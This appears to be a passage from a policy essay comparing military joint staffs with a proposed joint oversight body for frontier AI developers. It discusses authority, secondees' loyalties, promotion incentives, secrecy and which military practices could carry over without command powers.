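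The American service chiefs all answer to the president, who can settle disputes between them, whereas AI developers answer to their own boards and shareholders. The developers' leaders also disagree about who should have authority over them. Congress could settle that for companies that operate in the United States, but it couldn't give a US official command over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that Hassabis's plan doesn't explain how to make them submit their models. The president's Super Intelligence Force has no such authority over companies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists two external participants alongside the officials, but their participation doesn't give the force that authority.

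A soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits a crime. This duty to obey is weaker in coalitions, because countries lend their troops without giving up final control over them. In June 1999 Wesley Clark, NATO's American supreme commander, wanted troops to block the runway at Pristina airport in Kosovo so that Russian forces couldn't use it. The British general there, Michael Jackson, refused, and his government backed him. A secondee from an AI developer would be in a similar position whenever an order threatened her employer.

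Companies do obey when the law gives them no choice, as Anthropic did over Fable 5. Congress could therefore create a duty to obey specific orders, with fines or prison for defiance. It would have to define those orders fairly precisely in advance, whereas a general can give an order nobody foresaw.

A joint AI oversight body is less likely than a wartime military staff to have a shared enemy. Britain and the United States disagreed about how to defeat Germany but not about whether to do it. AI developers share some enemies, such as spies who try to steal their models, and cooperating against them should be relatively easy. However, a joint oversight body would deal mostly with dangers from its members' own products.

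Officials who name an enemy tend to name foreign competitors, which makes caution look like a concession. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, argued that slowing down wouldn't prevent adversaries from advancing the technology. He still supported oversight and wanted the government to verify companies' safety claims independently. But on a joint staff organised to beat China, a member who recommended a three-month pause would have to answer the charge that she was helping China. A law can't make all the developers fear a common enemy more than they fear each other, although a disaster might.

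Congress could change military careers because it already regulated officers' promotions and the Senate confirms generals and admirals. It has no comparable control over careers at a software company, though it could require a developer's head of safety to have served on the joint staff, or make companies publish how often they promote returning secondees. At first, there would be too few secondees for these promotion rates to be informative. Suppose 40 per cent of comparable employees are promoted within three years and a company has five returning secondees. Even if the secondees had the same chance of promotion, there would be about an 8 per cent chance (0.6⁵) that none of them was promoted, so that result wouldn't prove retaliation.

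Soldiers can't resign in the middle of a battle, but companies can leave a voluntary body whenever they like, or never join. In July 2026 xAI was still the only major frontier developer outside the industry's Frontier Model Forum. A statute could make membership compulsory for anyone who sells frontier models in the United States. Belfield suggests making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance, which would make it harder for companies to avoid the rules by moving abroad. But the people who understand the models could still quit, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Short of conscription, Congress can't force a researcher to stay, because the Constitution bans involuntary servitude.

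The last difference is that an AI developer gains customers and time to catch up when a rival's release slips. Military services also compete for money, and in 1949 the Navy lost a new aircraft carrier while the Air Force was buying bombers for a similar task. But in an operation, the Army gains nothing if the Navy's ships arrive late. Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company must not lose ground to competitors, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which cites The Information.

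Recusal rules and a policy of pausing every model with the same flaw would reduce the profit developers make from delaying a rival's model, but removing it would require something like a merger. In one of the futures Altman described to his staff, the main developers merge their research or channel it through a single international consortium. If they also shared the revenue, none of them would gain from delaying another's model. But they would all gain from lenient oversight of the consortium, and no competitor would be left with a reason to expose its mistakes.

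Governments can acquire the same interest. Zelikow and colleagues point out that a government relying on private developers for its defence has a stake in their profits and investment. Its officials might then hesitate to approve a long pause. Zelikow and colleagues also want to stop companies that receive special support from using it to gain an unfair advantage over others. Military services don't have to worry about this in the same way.

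### Independent members and secrecy

Military joint staffs have no independent members. Their officers come from the services whose plans they assess. Legislators, government auditors and courts can check the staff's work, but they don't take part in its planning. The military therefore offers no model for the rules on access, rank and appointment that independent members of an AI staff would need. The expert board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is an attempt to fill this gap, although a board at the top wouldn't see the evidence as early as independent researchers working in the teams would.

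Military organisation also favours secrecy, which sometimes weakens oversight. In 1943 Harry Truman, who led a Senate committee investigating waste in war contracts, began to ask about some unusually expensive plants that belonged to the Manhattan Project, which was building the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he did. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Stimson had good reason to keep the bomb secret from Germany, but he also stopped one of the country's best auditors from examining one of its largest projects.

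Easterly's council would have the same weakness. Its weekly assessments would be classified, so no outside researcher could check whether it had misread an incident.

Strict vetting would also exclude useful people. Zelikow and colleagues note that the leading companies depend on talent from many countries, and that enough of these workers must believe their mission makes more than one country safer. They also warn that American rules on arms exports could obstruct work with allies. A military staff can accept losing useful people to vetting because it recruits mostly from its own country's citizens, but an AI staff would have far fewer specialists to choose from.

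### What might work without command

An advocate of joint staffs could accept all these differences and still want to copy the mixed pairs, the joint careers and the single adviser. None of these practices strictly requires the power to command companies. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for example, commands no combat forces. His influence comes from having his own staff, speaking in his own name and being present when the president decides.

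Rival companies have also worked together without a commander. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, reports that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative has run tabletop exercises on AI, in which participants talk through a simulated emergency. Easterly concluded from the Collaborative that "fierce competitors" will cooperate on security when the government convenes them with a purpose, but she launched it, so she isn't a neutral judge. A company also gives up much less by sharing information about a hacker than by accepting a pause on its best model.

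Mixed pairs are the easiest feature to copy, because the head needs only the right to take people off a case, not power over the members' companies.

A single adviser would improve Easterly's council. As she describes it, rival developers and agencies would write a joint assessment every week, and they might well produce the sort of vague paper that the Joint Chiefs used to sign. A chair with their own analysts could instead write the assessment after hearing the members, and attach any dissent unchanged. The White House official would then get a clear recommendation and see who disagreed with it. The recommendation would still be only advice, so the official would need separate legal powers to act on it against a company's wishes.

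Joint careers are the hardest part of the military model to copy, because they worked in the armed forces only after Congress made promotion depend on them. The military reserve may be a better model than the Joint Staff. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve, because pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares make it hard for the government to compete with companies for AI experts. A reservist could keep her job at a developer and serve the government for part of the year.

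Federal law generally requires employers to give military reservists who return to civilian work the position and seniority they would have reached if they had never left. Congress could extend this protection to people who serve on an AI staff. But the protection works best where promotion comes with years of service, and AI developers promote mostly at their managers' discretion.
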